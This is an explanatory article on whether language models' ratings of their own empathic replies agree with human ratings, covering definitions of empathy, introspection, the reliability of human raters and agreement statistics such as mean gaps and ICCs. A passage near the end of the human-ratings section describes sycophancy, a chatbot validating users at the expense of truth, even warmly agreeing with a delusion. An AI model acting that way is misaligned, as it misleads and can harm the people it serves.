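# Are Language Models' Ratings of Their Own Empathy Calibrated Against Human Ratings?

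## What would it mean for a model to judge its own empathy correctly?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and writes by repeating such predictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models with extra training in following instructions. Many people now bring personal troubles to them. Recent surveys suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. If asked, a model that writes a comforting message will also give a numerical rating of how empathic the message is. Testing whether that rating agrees with people's opinions of the message is harder than it sounds, because "judging its own empathy" can mean several different things.

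Suppose a hospital asks a model to write what a physician might say to a fifty-year-old woman who is about to learn that she has pancreatic cancer. Someone then pastes the model's short speech into a new conversation with the same model and asks for an empathy score from 1 to 3. The model gives the speech a 3, but human readers give it a 2.

The case is invented, but the set-up comes from *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which models wrote such speeches for patients of different ages, schooling and diagnoses. The judge's instructions define each point on the scale. For how far the text shares the patient's feelings, a 1 means little or no emotional resonance, a 2 means the text acknowledges the feelings but only partly shares or validates them, and a 3 means it shares and validates them warmly. So the model and the readers in the example disagree about whether the speech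 is warm or only decent.

A model judge is a language model that scores texts, whoever wrote them. It receives the scoring instructions, the original request and the speech, and generates a reply as text, just as the speech was generated, with no separate tool for measuring empathy. In Yao and colleagues' set-up, the reply is a number with a one-sentence reason, and a small script extracts the number, such as the 3 given to the speech.

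### What readers rate when they rate empathy

Psychologists have never agreed on what empathy is. *Empathy* (Cuff, Brown and colleagues, 2014) counted 43 distinct definitions. A common distinction is between cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's feeling and situation, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. In text, a writer shows cognitive empathy by accurately reflecting what the person is going through, and affective empathy by expressing emotional resonance with them. Yao and colleagues give "I know you are sad and this is hard for you" as an example of cognitive empathy and "I feel sad for you and am here with you" as an example of affective empathy.

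The phrase "I feel sad for you" is close to the border between empathy (feeling as the other person does) and sympathy (feeling for them), which Cuff and colleagues want to keep separate. Some researchers also add a third, motivational component to empathy, the wish to relieve the other's distress. A rating of "3 out of 3 for empathy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of empathy was rated. For example, a speech could describe the woman's likely fears very precisely but in an impersonal tone, and earn a high cognitive score and a low affective one.

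A program may also feel nothing at all. *Large Language Models and Empathy* (Sorin, 2024) starts by defining empathy as experiencing another being's emotions within oneself. Read strictly, that definition means a speech can't be rated for empathy, because a speech has no emotions, and the question becomes whether the program has any.

Most rating studies avoid that argument by asking about perceived empathy, the empathy that readers or recipients find in a text, whatever its author feels. Researchers with different views about machines can all use this notion. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, state that AI does not and cannot have empathy, but study how empathic people find its messages. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, takes no side and refers to "expressions of empathy". Cuadra, Wang and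 colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, object even to "express" because it implies something inside that needs to get out. They prefer to say that conversational programs display empathy.

The reason this works is simple enough. Readers who know nothing about the author have only the words to go on. Swap a heartfelt author for an indifferent one, keep every word the same, and those readers have no grounds for changing their scores. (The top step of Yao and colleagues' affective scale asks whether the text "genuinely" shares the patient's feelings, which no reader can check. In practice a rater has to take this to mean that the text comes across as genuine.)

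Not everyone would accept judging a model's empathy by how people perceive it. The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard divided empathy into phases: a listener resonates inwardly with someone, the listener conveys that resonance, and the other person takes in that they have been understood. In *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, Barrett-Lennard (1993) holds that a listener who mirrors back the other's words and seems concerned, but has no inner response, has not expressed empathy. By that standard, a model without inner resonance never writes an empathic message, however good the message is. This seems defensible as a claim about the word "empathy". But Barrett-Lennard also held that the effect on the other person depends on whether that person perceives the understanding, and he treated this perception as something to measure separately. His objection therefore still allows us to study whether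 people perceive a model's messages as empathic.

His phases are useful for another reason. When a therapist reports on her own empathy, she reports mainly on the inner phase. Outside judges rate what she conveyed, and her client rates what arrived. Barrett-Lennard (1981), in *The empathy cycle*, warned of "considerable slippage" between these levels and expected measures taken at different phases to be moderately associated at best. A therapist whose client rates her lower than she rates herself may therefore be quite right about what she felt, and simply have failed to get it across. A model's score for a written speech has no such excuse, because the model and the human readers are scoring the same words. (The readers may disagree among themselves, and outsiders may see a message differently from the patient who receives it, so the human 2 isn't beyond question either.)

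### Scoring, describing and forecasting

The pancreatic cancer example involves a self-rating, which is a score that a model gives to the empathy of its own answer. Two other things are also called self-assessment, and evidence for one of the three doesn't apply to the others.

A self-description is a model's account of its general tendencies rather than of a particular text. Researchers usually obtain one by giving the model a questionnaire written for people. *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* presents one such questionnaire, which treats cognitive and affective empathy as at least partly separable. A person can answer it by drawing on years of dealing with friends and colleagues, but it is much less clear what a model's answers draw on. There is also no obvious human score to compare them with. The closest substitute would be the overall impression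 of people who have used the model a lot, or the average human rating of many of its responses, and either would require assumptions that a self-rating doesn't.

The remaining kind is a forecast, where someone asks the model what score a group of readers would give the speech. A model's forecast can differ from its self-rating without contradiction, just as a film critic can pan a film and correctly predict that audiences will love it. For example, a model could give the speech a 3 by its own reading of the scale and forecast that people will give it a 2. A forecast one point above the human score is wrong, whereas a self-rating one point above it might come from poor reading or from a different standard.

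Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour is easy to confuse with this question. *Looking Inward (2024)* describes a test in which a model predicts some property of its own response to a hypothetical prompt, and the researchers then run the prompt and check. A model's forecast of its empathy ratings can be checked in the same way, but the model has to predict how readers will behave, so knowing itself well might be of little help.

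Self-ratings also differ in what the model has in front of it when it gives the score.

In a blind self-rating, the model scores its own text in a fresh conversation, without being told that it wrote the text. Yao and colleagues' scoring prompt works this way, presenting the text as a "model response" without saying which model wrote it. The model might still recognise its own style.

In a labelled self-rating, the instructions also tell the model that it wrote the speech. This label doesn't change the words the patient would hear, so it shouldn't affect a score for perceived empathy. If the score does change, the label caused it. Researchers can test this further by putting the label on a text that someone else wrote.

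The model can also rate the speech within the same conversation, when a user reads it and immediately asks how empathic it was. Most ordinary users would probably do it this way. For research, this version is the hardest to interpret because much more than the label changes. The context now includes the original request, perhaps an instruction to be kind, and perhaps a thank-you from the user. Any of these could explain a score higher than the model's blind self-rating of the same speech.

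### Why a blind self-rating is a reading test

The 3 in the example is a blind self-rating, which can't show on its own that the model is vain or lacks self-knowledge.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly. The answer is about their own body, but nobody would call it introspection, because anyone in the room could also have read the thermometer.

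The missing element is privileged access, the philosophical term for a way of learning facts about oneself that outsiders don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback (2026)* gives the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them. Song and colleagues apply the idea to machines. Under their definition, a model introspects when it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

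Their experiment shows how to apply such a standard. They compared three ways of judging a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are. In the first, a model wrote a sentence and then judged its own setting in the same conversation. In the second, the same model judged the setting from the sentence in a fresh prompt, and in the third, a different model did. If the model that wrote the sentence has an inside view of its setting, it should judge the setting more accurately than the different model.

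In the case of the cancer speech, the speech takes the place of the thermometer. In the fresh conversation, the model that wrote it has only the request, the speech and the scale, and no memory of writing the speech. A second model given the same page has the same evidence. The first model may be more familiar with its own style, but that familiarity gives it no information about what happened while it was writing.

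A model's internal states produce its empathy score, but that doesn't make the score introspective, because internal states produce everything a model does. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a model labeling a film review as positive or negative. The model relies on its internal states to do this, yet no one takes the label as introspection about how it represents sentiment. A blind empathy score doesn't require either of the paper's two conditions for introspection in a strong sense: that the report depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, and that the model represent those states as its own, in addition to using them.

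So if a model's blind self-ratings matched human ratings perfectly, that would show only that the model reads text well. It wouldn't show that the model has empathy or knows anything about its own. Bad blind self-ratings show that the model reads poorly or uses an odd standard, not that it deceives itself.

Lacking an inside view matters little for judging perceived empathy, which depends on how the words strike people, because a careful reader can judge that from the text. It would matter more for self-descriptions, because a questionnaire asks about tendencies that the text doesn't show. Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access to such tendencies. *Looking Inward* argues that some models have privileged access to certain facts about their own behaviour. Singh and colleagues argue that current evidence can't establish introspection in their strong sense, and *Agentic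 Large Language Models (2026)* calls the results on privileged access mixed.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In machine learning, calibration usually means that the probability a model assigns to its answers matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers 80 per cent confidence, about eighty of them should be right.

An empathy score of 3 is not a probability, and no later event proves it right. For self-ratings, "calibrated" has to mean something closer to what it means for a bathroom scale: the readings agree with a reference. The reference here is the ratings of independent people, and agreement with them comes in two forms. Level agreement means that the model and the people give the same scores on the same scale. Rank agreement means that they put the answers in the same order, even if the scores differ. (The usual machine-learning sense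 could return through a forecast. Ask the model how likely it is that most readers will give the speech a 3, do this for many speeches, and one can count how often it happens.)

The self-human gap is the self-rating minus the mean human rating. In the cancer example it is plus one, which is an error in level. We can't judge rank from a single speech because that requires comparing several answers. The invented figures below, on the same scale from 1 to 3, show how a model can get one right and the other wrong. The models' ratings include half points because they are averaged over repeated runs.

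| Answer | Mean human rating | Generous model | Backwards model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| D | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 3.0 |

The generous model rates every answer half a point too high but ranks the answers in exactly the right order. The backwards model has the same average rating as the people, so it would look excellent in a summary that reported only averages, but it ranks the worst answer first. The flat model gives every answer the top rating, so its ratings can't be used to rank them. A generous model can easily end up doing this on a three-step scale, because its ratings soon reach the maximum.

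Only perfect level agreement guarantees perfect rank agreement. If people rate every answer between 1.9 and 2.1, a model that always gives a 2 is never off by more than 0.1, but its ratings can't distinguish a better answer from a worse one.

Which failure matters depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If the model writes five drafts and the hospital sends the one with the highest self-rating, rating every draft half a point too high does no harm, but ranking them in the wrong order does. If the hospital sends any draft that scores 3 or higher without human review, a model that rates every draft half a point too high is a problem even if it ranks them correctly, because the hospital would send answer D, which people rated 2.5.

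## How good a standard are human ratings of empathy?

When we judge a model by the self-human gap, we treat the mean human rating as the right answer. But other readers, or the same readers asked a slightly different question, might have rated the cancer speech 3 instead of 2, and the gap would have vanished with no change in the model. It therefore helps to know how consistent human ratings are before attributing the gap to the model.

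### Who rates, and what they are asked

The person who receives a comforting message has the best claim to judge it. But recipients' ratings are harder to collect, because researchers have to find people with troubles of their own and get each of them a reply. It is much easier to ask strangers to rate a reply to someone else's trouble. Some of these strangers are crowd workers paid through platforms such as Prolific, and others are clinicians, students, or patients standing in for the person who asked.

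Medical studies of empathy rely heavily on ratings from people other than the patient. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with professionals on questions from real patients. None of these studies had patients rate the answers to their own questions.

The wording of the question varies too. Raters judged how "empathetic or friendly" a response was in one study, its "empathy or bedside manner" in another, and its compassion in a third. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, typically a single question with a five-point scale. The other used the CARE scale, a validated set of ten questions about a consultation. In that study ChatGPT scored only 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest lead in any of the pooled studies that favoured it.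 One study can't show that better questionnaires shrink the lead, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the lead in the other studies.

### Readers often find the model more empathic

In 13 of the 15 studies, at least one chatbot scored higher for empathy than the professionals. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies with usable data, Howcroft and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than the professionals' (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. They also express this as a 73% chance that ChatGPT comes across as more empathic than a practitioner in a direct comparison.

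The 73% appears to be a conversion of ChatGPT's average lead of 0.87 standard deviations, not a count of how often its responses were rated higher in direct comparisons. If both sets of ratings are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, then in units of that standard deviation, the difference between a random ChatGPT rating and a random professional's rating has a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that this difference is positive is Φ(0.87/√2) ≈ 0.73, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

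The results behind the average also varied widely. Dermatologists scored 0.99 standard deviations higher than ChatGPT in one study, while ChatGPT scored 2.08 higher than hospital staff who answer complaints in another. Every pooled study used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the average applies only to models from 2023 and 2024. Six of the reviewed studies took material from public forums, where doctors probably write in a hurry, so ChatGPT may sometimes have been compared with weak replies.

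Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, gave human writers a better chance against GPT-4. They wrote ten short first-person accounts, five about happy experiences and five about unhappy ones. For the first two experiments, ten crowd workers replied to every account and a panel picked the five most compassionate writers. For the other two, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the replies. GPT-4 was asked for an appropriate empathetic response and wrote the competing replies.

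Then 556 crowd workers compared the replies in pairs. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected the emotional state in the account, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was. The researchers reversed the impersonality score and averaged the three.

| Experiment | Human writers | Human mean | GPT-4 mean | GPT-4's lead, authors hidden | GPT-4's lead, authors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
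| 1 | Selected crowd workers | 3.50 | 4.08 | 0.58 | – |
| 2 | Selected crowd workers | 3.60 | 4.06 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | 3.47 | 4.08 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | 3.41 | 3.91 | – | 0.50 |

GPT-4 scored highest every time, and its lead was larger on the unhappy accounts than on the happy ones (0.85 against 0.32 in the first experiment). The crisis-line volunteers did no better than the selected crowd workers. This is not very surprising, since the volunteers train for telephone calls, and writing a paragraph to an imaginary stranger is a different skill.

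### A template that people like

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the language of the replies. Three models and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field replied to 101 Reddit posts. Then 500 crowd workers rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, compared with 4.14 for Llama 3.1, 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.20 for Qwen 2.5.

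Coders also marked which of ten tactics each phrase used, such as paraphrasing the person's situation, validating their feelings, giving advice or disclosing a similar experience. Nearly all the model replies paraphrased (97 to 100%), validated (90 to 96%) and gave advice (89 to 99%). The human writers often used these tactics too, but they used a wider range. For example, 17% of their replies disclosed a similar experience, which no model reply did.

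The models also use their tactics in much the same order. A typical reply starts by paraphrasing and validating, perhaps after an "I'm so sorry", and then alternates advice and information with encouragement and more validation. One template for this pattern fit 83 to 90% of the model replies and 40% of the human ones. Because the researchers built the template from these replies, they also tested it on 1,000 new posts with newer versions of the models. It fit 60 to 83% of those model replies, but only 6% of highly rated comments by Reddit users.

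Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template helps explain why people like the models' replies. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A test would have people rate replies with and without the template while holding the rest constant. Length seems a weaker explanation here, because Llama's replies averaged 147 words against 234 for the human ones and still scored higher. Length may matter elsewhere. In a study of plastic surgery questions in Howcroft and colleagues' review, ChatGPT's lead was no longer significant when its answers were brief.

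The repetition also limits what the ratings mean. A formula that seems attentive the first time may grate on someone who has seen it every evening for a month, but each crowd worker read only four to eight replies. The repetition probably also makes ranking harder, because replies that follow the same template are harder to tell apart.

Given these findings, a high self-rating isn't enough to show that a model is wrong, even if the model rates itself above trained people. If GPT-4 Turbo had given its own replies an average of 4.2 and the human replies 3.7, it would have looked biased towards itself, but the crowd workers gave almost exactly those scores.

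### What changes when readers know a machine wrote it

In the second and third of Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's lead fell by more than half when readers saw who had written each reply. Both GPT-4's and people's replies were accurately labelled, so the lead could have shrunk because readers rated GPT-4's replies lower or the human replies higher.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied the stated author of a text independently of its real author. They took 50 pieces of advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend facing a break-up, and chose the ones that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. They then told some crowd workers that people had written the texts and others that an AI had, regardless of who had written them.

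In their first experiment, with 641 participants in the final sample, the label made no significant difference. However, 288 of the 931 people who took part couldn't correctly recall their instructions, so the researchers excluded them and made the label more prominent in the second experiment, repeating it on every page with an icon. In that experiment, with 500 participants, the AI label lowered the mean rating for overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and for emotional empathy (their term for affective empathy) from 3.41 to 3.08. The effects on cognitive and motivational empathy were not significant at the study's strict threshold of 0.01, but with p-values of 0.04 and 0.012, they may still be real.

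GPT-4's texts still scored higher than the human ones on cognitive empathy (4.17 against 3.50) and motivational empathy (4.28 against 3.93), and the label didn't significantly change either difference. Whether a human or GPT-4 had actually written the text didn't significantly affect emotional empathy ratings in either experiment.

The right human score to use as the reference depends on the comparison. A model's blind self-rating should be compared with scores from readers who don't know the author, since both depend on the words alone. But people who confide in a chatbot usually know what they are talking to, so scores from readers who are told that an AI wrote the response are closer to their experience. If being told lowers readers' scores by a third of a point on a five-point scale, that is enough to make a model that agrees with uninformed readers appear to overrate its empathy when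 compared with informed ones.

Labelling a reply as written by an AI or a person may affect recipients' ratings more than bystanders'. In a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, summarised by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, participants described a difficult situation of their own and then rated replies from Bing Chat or from people. The AI replies generally did better, but when the replies were accurately labelled, participants felt equally heard by both. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' bystanders still favoured GPT-4 when they knew who had written each reply. Recipients in a study by Rubin and colleagues (2025) perceived less empathy when they believed a reply came from an AI, and Festor and colleagues report that they were willing to wait much longer for a human reply. The bystander and recipient studies used different systems and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test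 would have recipients and bystanders rate the same messages.

### Psychiatrists, volunteers and individual taste

Raters' professional background can also affect how high the scores are. *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 and Claude 4.5, on 48 common mental health questions. Two psychiatrists and two volunteers without medical training rated the answers separately, and a third person in each group helped settle disagreements. Both groups used the same five-point scale, and their instructions defined empathy as making a potential user feel understood, respected, supported and not judged.

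The psychiatrists gave a 4 or 5 to 109 of the 384 answers (28%), and the volunteers gave one to 46 (12%). For Gemini 3.0 Pro the counts were 26 and 13 out of 48, and for GPT-5.2 they were 7 and 0. So a model that scored its own answers exactly as the psychiatrists did would have perfect level agreement with them but would overrate itself relative to the volunteers.

The two groups agreed better on rank, at least near the top, where both put Gemini 3.0 Pro and the two DeepSeek models in the first three places. They disagreed lower down, where the psychiatrists ranked the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 last and the volunteers ranked it joint fourth, although both groups gave it four high scores.

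Wang and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists may look for clinically appropriate reassurance while the public wants warmth and validation. The psychiatrists' opinion of the content may also have affected their empathy scores, because they rated the same answers for information quality. But each group had two main raters, so one unusually strict volunteer could produce much of the difference. The volunteers also weren't patients.

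Lay readers are not always harder to please than experts. Howcroft and colleagues' review includes a study of questions about lupus, in which both rheumatologists and patients compared ChatGPT's answers with those of rheumatologists. For the English answers, the patients put ChatGPT 1.32 points ahead on a scale from 0 to 10, while the rheumatologists saw almost no difference (0.13). For the Chinese answers, the rheumatologists saw the larger lead (0.48 against 0.18). Because the difference between the two groups changed direction, no fixed correction would turn expert scores into patient scores.

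Human ratings of empathy depend at least as much on the task as on the rater. The volunteers' median score was 2 for six of Wang and colleagues' eight chatbots, while Gueorguieva and colleagues' crowd workers gave older models averages above 4, also on a five-point scale. Gueorguieva and colleagues asked the models to respond empathically to personal stories, while Wang and colleagues asked their chatbots questions about mental illness without requesting empathy. A self-rating of 4 could therefore be accurate in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study but two points too high in Wang and colleagues' study.

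Individual raters also differ, even within one crowd. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, differences between raters accounted for 27 to 32% of the variation in scores and differences between texts for only 19 to 22%, so a single score depends more on how high the rater tends to score than on the text. The rest of the variation was noise and personal reactions to particular texts.

Averaging several people's ratings reduces the noise. If texts account for a share *t* of the variation in single scores, and *k* different people rate each text, then texts account for *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)/*k*) of the variation in the averages. With *t* at 0.2, that share is half with four raters and about four-fifths with 15. Gueorguieva and colleagues guaranteed only four ratings per reply. That is enough for comparing models with people, because the noise mostly cancels over hundreds of replies, but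 it makes rankings of individual replies unreliable. If the same shares held in their data, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the four-person averages at only about 0.71 (the square root of a half).

### What a good rating leaves open

With enough raters, the mean human rating can show how a certain kind of reader receives a text under certain conditions, but not whether the text helped anyone. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed studies in which bystanders scored written answers, and they call the effect of the higher scores on patients' health uncertain. A reply can also please readers without helping them. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that constant validation looks a lot like sycophancy, where a chatbot affirms its user at the expense of the truth. A reply that warmly agrees with someone's delusion might score well for empathy and still do harm.

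Ratings can't show that the author felt anything, either. Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy with the statement "The author seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". The human texts scored about the same as GPT-4's, though one might expect them to score much higher if readers could detect real feeling in the words. The human writers were advising an imaginary friend, so they may not have felt much. Festor and colleagues interpret their results as support for the view that machines fail at emotional empathy because they have no emotions, but a tie with human writers is weak evidence for that. In the second experiment, the emotional score for the same set of texts fell by a third of a point when the label changed from "human" to "AI", so part of the score came from what readers believed about the author.

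## How is the gap between self-ratings and human ratings measured?

Human scores change with the question asked and with what raters know about the author, so a fair comparison between self-ratings and human ratings must keep everything the same except the rater. The gap is then simple to calculate, but no single number can show that a model is calibrated.

### Collecting the two sets of ratings

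The first step is to collect a set of answers, which should all come from the model under test and resemble what it writes in ordinary use, including its mediocre answers. If the set contains only the model's best answers, they may differ too little to rank. If it includes dreadful ones, rank agreement looks better than it would in practice, because almost any judge can tell a dreadful answer from a good one. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people rate 300 of 2,500 model responses, chosen to cover the low, middle and high thirds of the scores from model judges. Contreras notes that the agreement between people and model judges on these 300 therefore comes from a deliberately varied set.

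Next, the model scores each answer in a fresh conversation. It is better to average several runs, because models choose their words partly at random and may give the same answer a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Contreras, who gave models questionnaires rather than answers to score, asked every question 30 times. For some models, the probability of each possible reply is also available, which gives the average without repeated runs. For example, a model with a 70% chance of replying 4 and a 30% chance of replying 5 has an expected score of 4.3. For the seven models where this check was possible, the two methods agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.999), so 30 runs were more than enough.

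The human ratings should come from people who have not seen the self-ratings, since knowing that a model gave itself a 5 would probably raise their own scores. Yao and colleagues hid the models' scores from their raters but otherwise gave them the same material that the model judges received. However, the raters were four members of the research team, who presumably knew what the study was testing.

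Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, told their raters less. Three experts with psychiatric training scored replies in 1,000 mental health conversations without knowing whether a person or one of nine models had written each reply. Four model judges scored the same replies for the same seven qualities, including empathy, on the same five-point scale. Badawi and colleagues left out the scores that judges gave to their own replies, so their results concern model judges in general rather than self-ratings. (A study that keeps both kinds of score can try to separate self-preference from leniency.)

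Self-ratings and human ratings are easier to compare when they use the same scale. If the model scores answers out of 10 and people score them out of 5, halving the model's scores puts the numbers in the same range, but an 8 out of 10 may not mean the same as a 4 out of 5. Any gap in level could then come from the conversion.

### Four ways to compare the scores

Each answer now has two scores. Let *n* be the number of answers, *sᵢ* the self-rating of answer *i* (averaged over runs) and *hᵢ* the mean human rating of the same answer. The mean signed gap is the average of the self-human gaps, where Σ means "add up over all the answers":

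mean gap = (1/*n*) Σ (*sᵢ* − *hᵢ*)

A positive gap means that the model overrates itself on average. The sign is worth checking in any published table, because the order of subtraction can differ from the one stated. For example, Yao and colleagues describe one set of gaps as GPT-4o's rating minus Claude's, but their negative numbers mean that GPT-4o gave the higher scores.

The correlation across answers measures whether the answers that people rate higher also get higher self-ratings:

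*r* = Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*hᵢ* − *h̄*) / √[Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² × Σ (*hᵢ* − *h̄*)²]

Here *s̄* is the average self-rating and *h̄* the average human rating over the whole set. The result ranges from −1 to 1. It doesn't change if we add a point to every self-rating or double the distances between them.

The other two measures are intraclass correlation coefficients, or ICCs. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain them by splitting every score into four parts: an overall average, the amount by which this answer is truly better or worse than average, the rater's constant bias, and noise. An ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between answers. Writing *V* for the variance of each part (a measure of how spread out it is), the two versions estimate:

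ICC(C,1): *V*(answers) / [*V*(answers) + *V*(noise)]

ICC(A,1): *V*(answers) / [*V*(answers) + *V*(bias) + *V*(noise)]

In ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1), C stands for consistency and A for absolute agreement. The 1 means that the coefficient describes single raters' scores, with the human average counted as one rater. Only ICC(A,1) includes bias, so if a model is lenient by a constant amount, its ICC(A,1) falls but its ICC(C,1) doesn't change. Liljequist and colleagues treat an ICC(C,1) well above the ICC(A,1) as a sign of bias, and recommend reporting both when bias is present.

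To calculate them from actual scores:

ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (*k* − 1) × MSE]

ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (*k* − 1) × MSE + (*k*/*n*) × (MSC − MSE)]

The number of raters, *k*, is 2, because the model is one and the human average is the other. MSR, MSC and MSE are "mean squares", which capture the variation between answers, the variation between raters and whatever is left over. With two raters they take a short form, using variances that divide by *n* − 1:

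- MSR is half the variance of the sums *sᵢ* + *hᵢ*.
- MSE is half the variance of the gaps *sᵢ* − *hᵢ*.
- MSC is *n*/2 times the square of the mean gap.

Badawi and colleagues use ICC(C,1) to check whether a judge preserves the human ranking of answers. A high value reasonably indicates that it does. A low value is more ambiguous, because ICC(C,1) also drops when the differences between the judge's scores are larger or smaller than those between the human scores. If a judge ranks every answer correctly but each difference is half as large as in the human ratings, the correlation is 1 but ICC(C,1) is only 0.8.

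### Three invented models

New versions of the generous, flat and backwards models show how the measures work. Suppose people give five answers average scores of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0. Model A adds 0.8 to each score, Model B gives every answer a 3.0, and Model C reverses the order of the scores.

| | Human mean | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
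| Answer 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Answer 3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Answer 4 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Answer 5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean gap | – | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | – | 1 | undefined | −1 |
| ICC(C,1) | – | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ICC(A,1) | – | 0.66 | 0 | −1.67 |
| Mean squared gap | – | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

For Model A, the sums of the two scores are 4.8, 5.8, 6.8, 7.8 and 8.8. Their variance is 2.5, so MSR is 1.25. Every gap is 0.8, so the variance of the gaps and MSE are both 0. MSC is 5/2 × 0.8² = 1.6. ICC(C,1) is 1.25/1.25 = 1, and ICC(A,1) is 1.25/(1.25 + 0.4 × 1.6) = 1.25/1.89 ≈ 0.66.

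Model B's correlation is undefined because its scores never vary, so the formula divides by zero. Its MSR and MSE are equal, which makes both ICCs zero. Model C's ICC(A,1) is −1.67, even though the ICC is meant to estimate a share of variance, which can't be negative. Liljequist and colleagues describe a negative ICC as an unlucky estimate, most likely in small samples. Model C's is negative for a different reason. The formula assumes that both raters' scores reflect the same true differences plus some noise, but Model C's scores run opposite to the human ratings. The value is best read as "no agreement", without interpreting its exact size.

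Models B and C both have a mean gap of zero, although neither can identify the best answer. So a mean gap of zero does not show that a model is calibrated. Averaging the squared gaps doesn't fix this, because Model B then scores better than Model A. Badawi and colleagues likewise found that mean squared error did not capture consistency and agreement in their data.

They also report that GPT-4o scored the empathy of other writers' replies 0.82 points higher than the experts did, with an ICC(C,1) of 0.84 and an ICC(A,1) of 0.29. That gap is almost the same as Model A's, but Model A's ICC(A,1) is much higher, at 0.66. One reason is that an ICC depends on how much the rated items differ. If the human scores for the five invented answers ran only from 2.5 to 3.5, Model A's ICC(A,1) would fall from 0.66 to 0.33 without any change in its behaviour.

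Badawi and colleagues averaged each writer's scores over the 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICCs, so the 0.84 measures how well GPT-4o ranks nine writers. It is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o can pick the better of two replies. With only nine writers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89. The mean squared error of 1.39 is more informative about single replies, because it appears to come from individual scores. The constant gap accounts for about 0.67 of it (0.817²). The remaining 0.72 corresponds to a typical error of 0.85 points in either direction, some of which is noise in the experts' own ratings.

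### When most answers get the top score

A scale stops being informative when nearly every answer gets the top score. Yao and colleagues chose a three-point scale because people find it hard to tell a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale. GPT-4o never gave a 1 for cognitive empathy, and its scores for 312 answers averaged 2.85, so about 85% of them were 3s. On the answers that GPT-4o wrote, its cognitive empathy scores and Claude 3.7's differed by only 0.11 on average, but their correlation was −0.01.

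Even two excellent judges of cognitive empathy might show almost no correlation if nearly all the answers were about equally good, because only noise would be left to correlate. So a near-zero correlation doesn't show that one of the two judges can't judge cognitive empathy. Counting how often they agree doesn't help either, because two judges who each give a 3 to a random 85% of answers and a 2 to the rest will match about 75% of the time by chance.

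In Badawi and colleagues' study, the experts' safety scores were also clustered near the top of the scale. The averages for the nine models ran from 4.46 to 4.96 out of 5, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for the quality of guidance. The model judges' average safety scores were within 0.25 points of the experts', but the ICC(C,1) values were only 0.26 to 0.69. Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety may require expertise that current models lack. That may be true, but such a narrow range of scores near the ceiling would lower the ICC even for a well-qualified judge.

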